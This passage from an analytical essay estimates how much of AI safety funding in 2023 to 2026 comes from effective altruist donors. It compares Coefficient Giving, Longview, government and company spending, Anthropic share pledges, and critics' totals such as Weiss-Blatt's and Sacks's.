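An earlier projection by the reader who entered $20 million for the UK taskforce came to $189 million, including $80 million for Open Philanthropy, $30 million for company laboratories and $30 million for the Future of Life Institute. The reader doubted the Future of Life Institute figure at the time, and McAleese later estimated it at $5 million.

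Open Philanthropy's own estimate of the field is far higher than either total. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) puts philanthropy for climate risk at $9 billion to $15 billion in 2023. It estimates that this was about 20 times as much as philanthropy for AI safety and security in 2024. Dividing by 20 gives:

**$9 billion ÷ 20 = $450 million, and $15 billion ÷ 20 = $750 million**

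This is 5 to 8 times McAleese's $88 million. The difference is too large to be due to rounding, because on McAleese's figure climate philanthropy would be at least 100 times as large. Open Philanthropy also had no obvious reason to exaggerate, since it was asking other donors for help and a smaller total would have made the field look even more neglected.

Part of the gap comes from definitions. The category in Berger and Oehlsen's *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* is broader than McAleese's because it also includes journalism, public awareness, information security, think tanks and career advice.

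Open Philanthropy's database also lists some AI safety grants under other headings, so a tally that relied on the label for AI risk would miss them. The *AI Safety Support* entry, from May 2024, puts $2.4 million for MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, under "Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building". The *FAR AI* entry puts $1.8 million for AI safety events and outreach under the same heading.

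McAleese's $63.6 million looks low for Open Philanthropy as a whole. Berger (2025), in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, says the organisation committed roughly $50 million to technical safety research in 2024, a rate he later thought was "too slow". That would leave less than $14 million for AI policy, governance and everything else. Some of the 2024 grants may also have entered the database after McAleese's last update.

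The database also generally leaves out money that Open Philanthropy directs from donors other than Good Ventures. According to Berger, these donors provided about 15% of the funds Open Philanthropy raised or directed across all causes in 2024. If their share was the same for AI safety, they gave about $11 million to it. Their share may have been lower, because much of their money went to fighting lead poisoning.

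Other donors are missing altogether. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* reports that Longview directed over $60 million in 2025, more than twice its 2024 figure, so it directed less than about $30 million in 2024. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which pools money from several donors, had raised $30 million over three years, or about $10 million a year. Tallinn's unlisted giving could add another $20 million.

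Adding all of these at their highest values brings the philanthropic total to about $160 million. This leaves at least $290 million unexplained, before removing any overlap between the funders. Grants under other headings could fill some of the gap, but to fill all of it they would have to total several times what McAleese found from Open Philanthropy. Coefficient Giving does not publish the calculation behind its estimate, so it isn't possible to say how much of the difference comes from a wider definition and how much from donors nobody else has counted.

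The effect on the EA share depends on whose money is missing. If Todd and Coefficient Giving are both right and mean the same thing by AI safety, Good Ventures gave more than $225 million in 2024. That is over three times McAleese's figure, and nearly as much as the roughly $250 million increase in published totals for Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants between 2023 and November 2025. It seems more likely that Coefficient Giving was counting a broader field than Todd was.

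A larger philanthropic total would also make company spending matter less. If philanthropy came to $450 million and Good Ventures supplied half of it, adding $32 million for company teams would lower its share only to 47%. In the 2023 table, however, including companies and universities reduces the strict share by a third. The effect of including companies on the EA share therefore depends on how much philanthropists give under every heading and how much companies spend on safety, including computing. Outsiders can only estimate both amounts roughly.

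## 2025 and 2026: larger grants, new donors and the critics' totals

Coefficient Giving says in its 2026 post *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* that it committed $168 million in 2024 to technical AI safety, security and building up the field. McAleese had found $63.6 million in the organisation's database. Using the higher figure raises the strict share of philanthropy for 2024 from 77% to 89%, and the broad share from 92% to 96%.

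It doesn't explain Coefficient Giving's estimate of $450 million to $750 million for the whole field that year. If that estimate were right, Coefficient Giving would have supplied only 22% to 37% of the money, well below the "more than half" that Todd attributed to Good Ventures alone.

Coefficient Giving's commitments rose to $351 million in 2025, and it was on track for more than $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. It says it is hurrying mainly because very powerful AI may arrive within a few years and because it wants the field to be ready for a wave of new donors. It has also shortened its investigations. A $10 million grant for an institute that will encourage mathematicians to work on AI safety took 12 days from the first conversation.

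### Shares of the listed philanthropy

A mid-2026 bulletin of AI safety funders gives figures for most of the large donors, but only one number each, with no clear year, for the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund. Both numbers look like rough annual rates, so the table uses them for both years. The table leaves out two small grantmakers, Manifund and BlueDot Impact, because some of their money comes from other funders on the list.

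| Funder | 2025, $ million | 2026 forecast, $ million | Counts as EA money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 400 | 1,000 | Strict and broad |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 350 | Strict and broad |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | 35 | 30 | Broad only |
| Macroscopic Ventures | 30 | 100 | Strict and broad |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 | No |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 10 | 10 | No |
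| LTFF | 3 | 3 | Strict and broad |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | No |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 20 | No |
| **Total** | **548** | **1,783** | |
| **Coefficient Giving's share** | **73%** | **56%** | |
| **Strict share** | **90%** | **81%** | |
| **Broad share** | **96%** | **83%** | |

The OpenAI Foundation accounts for all of the apparent nine-percentage-point fall in the strict share in 2026. Without the foundation, the share would rise to 95%. The foundation had announced $130 million of its planned $1 billion in grants when the bulletin came out. The $250 million is a guess for its "AI resilience" programme, which covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI's effects on young people as well as the safety of AI models. If a quarter of that $250 million goes to model safety, the strict share for 2026 is 91%, about the same as in 2025.

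Longview is growing even faster, which also reduces Coefficient Giving's own share. The forecast assumes that Longview will direct as much money in the second half of 2026 as in the first. If it does, researchers will have a second large EA funder to apply to, as they briefly did in 2022, but the strict share won't change much.

The 2025 figures are firmer, though they have problems too:

- The $400 million for Coefficient Giving comes from public grants in two of its funds, so it misses unpublished grants. Coefficient Giving's own $351 million is lower, perhaps because one of the two funds also pays for work on other catastrophic risks. Using $351 million lowers the strict share only to 89%.
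- SFF's $35 million includes other causes. Sorting its 89 recipients by what they do puts about $29 million in AI and most of the rest in biosecurity. This makes almost no difference, but Tallinn's unlisted giving might. If he gave another $35 million outside SFF, the strict share for 2025 falls to 85%.
- The Future of Life Institute isn't on the list at all, so the widest share can't be calculated. Every $50 million from missing donors outside the strict count would lower the strict share for 2025 by about eight points.

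The $1 billion forecast for Coefficient Giving also includes money that recipients will spend in later years. Coefficient Giving recently recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. Its largest AI safety grant ever was $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation for alignment research. If half of the $1 billion is for later years, the strict share for 2026 is 74%. That is probably too low, because other funders also make multi-year grants.

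### Adding governments and companies

US government spending is too small to change the strict share much. Congress gave the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the US AI Safety Institute, up to $10 million for fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The think tank IFP puts the center's operating budget at $15 million and estimates that it needs at least $84 million a year. Adding the full $15 million to the 2026 total leaves the strict share at 81%. NIST (2026), the center's parent agency, plans to raise the center's budget to $28 million in fiscal 2027, which wouldn't change the share much either.

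Britain spends more. In *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), HM Treasury promises an additional £120 million ($161 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*) for the AI Security Institute, the successor to the 2023 taskforce. The announcement doesn't give the institute's existing budget or the number of years the new money will cover. Counting all the new money in 2026, along with the American $15 million, lowers the strict share to 74% and the broad share to 76%. Spreading the British money over three years gives 78% and 80%. Including the institute's existing budget would lower these shares further.

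The same British package includes a £100 million laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats. OpenAI and Anthropic have offered the laboratory up to £200 million in credits for their models. Neither sum belongs in the total, because the laboratory's main purpose is to use AI against disease, not to make AI safer.

The latest published estimate of company spending still seems to be McAleese's $32 million for 2023, which is too old to be much use. To bring the strict share of the 2026 total down to half, companies would need to spend about $1.1 billion on safety. At McAleese's $600,000 per person, that would pay for nearly 1,900 researchers, which is a lot given that Anthropic has 5,300 employees in total. The number would be smaller if computing now makes up more of the cost. For 2025, companies would have needed to spend only about $440 million, enough for some 730 people. EA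 donors therefore probably supply more than half of the money in 2026 even with company spending included, but it is hard to be confident about 2025.

### Gifts of Anthropic shares

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026 at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, and a small part of the resulting gifts could exceed everything in the table. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, describes three sources:

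- **The company.** Anthropic put 5% of its shares, worth about $74 billion, into a Public Benefit Fund. It has not said when the fund will start distributing money.
- **Employees.** They have pledged about $23 billion in shares. Anthropic matches these gifts, up to three shares for each one pledged, which would add roughly $53 billion.
- **The seven co-founders.** They have pledged 80% of their own shares, worth $112 billion at the offer price. The pledges are not legally binding, and the founders have not decided who will get the money.

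Very little of this will reach AI safety groups in 2026. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and the founders may have to wait until November. Employees can also put shares into donor-advised funds, accounts that give donors an immediate tax deduction but have no deadline for giving the money to charities.

Suppose 1% of the employees' pledges and the company's matching gifts, or $760 million, went to AI safety in a single year, and other funders gave the amounts forecast in the table for 2026. The strict share would be 87% if the new donors counted as EA and 57% if they did not. The classification of Anthropic's employees could soon affect the share as much as Tallinn's did in 2023.

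There is a case for counting Anthropic's employees as effective altruist donors. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, calls Coefficient Giving a favourite of Anthropic's executives. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, reports that two founders, Jared Kaplan and Dario Amodei, spent a car journey as students discussing which charitable causes could do the most good. But an interest in effective charity doesn't make all 5,300 employees members of the movement. Berger told Smith that nobody knows how much these donors will give because they are "just [a] bunch of individuals", and that Coefficient Giving is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation". At least one founder plans to give to a federal savings programme for children, which is not a typical EA cause.

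In practice, the strict count would classify these donors by the route their money takes. A gift through Coefficient Giving or Longview would count as EA money, but the same person's gift directly to a research group would not. This weakness in the count will get worse as more of the money at EA funders comes from people other than Moskovitz and Tuna.

New donors, whatever their views on EA, would also make the field less independent of AI companies. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz are already "pretty leveraged into AI". If so, a crash in AI shares would hurt both the old donors and the new ones. Chen asked a few people with relevant knowledge how likely the leading AI companies were to lose about 80% of their value within two years. One passed on a 10% estimate from Anthropic's model Claude, but would have guessed higher.

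### Election spending

None of these figures includes money for election campaigns. *AI safety money floods into political races*, an Axios article (Curi, 2026), reports that AI safety groups and individual donors had spent $48 million on the 2026 American elections by mid-October. That is less than 3% of the philanthropy forecast for the year.

The donors include Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency investment fund and is active in New York's EA community, and researchers at OpenAI and Redwood. Anthropic has separately given $40 million to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, which Canelakes classes as policy spending, not charity. Hashim and Irwin (2026) report in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes much AI regulation and is backed by technology investors, had spent $28.4 million.

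### What is in the critics' totals

In November 2025 David Sacks blamed public distrust of AI on a $1 billion "Doomer Industrial Complex" paid for by EA billionaires. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) traces his figure to Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who has spent years mapping the organisations that warn about AI. Her total in 2023 was about half a billion dollars.

Most of that increase came from including a single gift. In a post on X, reproduced in the link collection *Test Information Space*, Weiss-Blatt explained that two summaries of public data, totaling $500 million and $883 million, had left out the Future of Life Institute's $665 million. Adding it raised the totals to roughly $1.1 billion and $1.5 billion. The $665 million is Buterin's cryptocurrency gift from 2021, so donors did not double their giving between her two totals. Without the gift, both summaries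 fall below the $1 billion that Sacks used.

Sacks also overstated the role of Bankman-Fried. The FTX Future Fund's AI grants came to about $32 million, or some 3% of a billion.

Weiss-Blatt's total reached $2.879 billion in October 2026. More than a third of it is money that Coefficient Giving was expected to commit during 2026, so the second column of figures excludes $1 billion.

| Source | Her total, $ million | Without the 2026 projection, $ million |
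|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 2,034 | 1,034 |
| Future of Life Institute and its network | 486 | 486 |
| SFF | 216 | 216 |
| Macroscopic Ventures | 112 | 112 |
| Schmidt Sciences | 30 | 30 |
| **Total (rounded separately)** | **2,879** | **1,879** |
| **Strict share** | **75%** | **61%** |
| **Broad share** | **82%** | **72%** |
| **Widest share** | **99%** | **98%** |

Subtracting the full $1 billion removes a little too much, since Coefficient Giving had already committed $352 million in August. Adding that back gives about $2.2 billion.

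Her figure for Coefficient Giving is otherwise reasonable. McAleese's tally up to 2023 is $336 million, and Coefficient Giving's own figures for 2024 and 2025 add $519 million, for a total of $855 million. Weiss-Blatt's figure is about $180 million higher, before the projection. Older grants filed under headings other than AI could explain much of the difference, because the database missed so much in 2024. Her $216 million figure for SFF is harder to match. McAleese's yearly figures and the 2025 grants for AI add up to less than half of that, so Weiss-Blatt may have included SFF's other causes or grants planned for 2026.

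The widest share, 99%, supports the critics less than it appears to because it is nearly circular, like the broad shares from McAleese's tally. The widest count includes every funder in her breakdown except Schmidt Sciences. The breakdown has no line for the OpenAI Foundation, governments or company safety teams. It also has none for Longview, so in that respect it understates EA money.

### Is the movement built from the top down?

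Weiss-Blatt uses these sums to argue that the campaign against AI risk is a "top down" movement rather than a grassroots one. Her map includes hundreds of think tanks, university laboratories, nonprofits and blogs, and she traces much of their money to Moskovitz, Tallinn, Buterin and Bankman-Fried. A long list of organisations can look like widespread independent concern even when the same few people fund most of them.

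This is largely right as a description of who funds the organisations. Four funders supplied 96% of the listed philanthropy in 2025. Open Philanthropy did not dispute the funding in its reply to Roytburg. Its spokesperson said that leaders across the political spectrum share its view of the risks, and that it supports "thoughtful nonpartisan work" to manage them while realising AI's benefits.

Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about EA, told Roytburg that the network is "more fragmented and less sinister" than Weiss-Blatt and Sacks suggest. The similar language used by groups on Weiss-Blatt's map doesn't show that anyone coordinates them. Adelstein also argued that a risk is no less real because some wealthy people believe in it. He is right, but Weiss-Blatt could accept this and still say that the movement would be far smaller without its donors. Berger more or less agrees with her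 on that. He told Smith that organisations like Redwood "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support", and he thinks philanthropy should pay for such work until governments are ready to regulate.

Sacks goes beyond Weiss-Blatt's funding data and claims that the donors' money changed public opinion. He cites a poll in which 83% of people in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. The two countries differ in too many other ways for the poll to show the effect of grants.

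If the donors had created the distrust, people would probably worry most about the risks the donors emphasise. Adelstein says people mostly worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports a similar finding from the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who work on AI safety. The public ranked existential risk lowest among its concerns about AI, below job losses and harm to human relationships. The foundation had little reason to want that result, since it is trying to raise alarm about AI safety.
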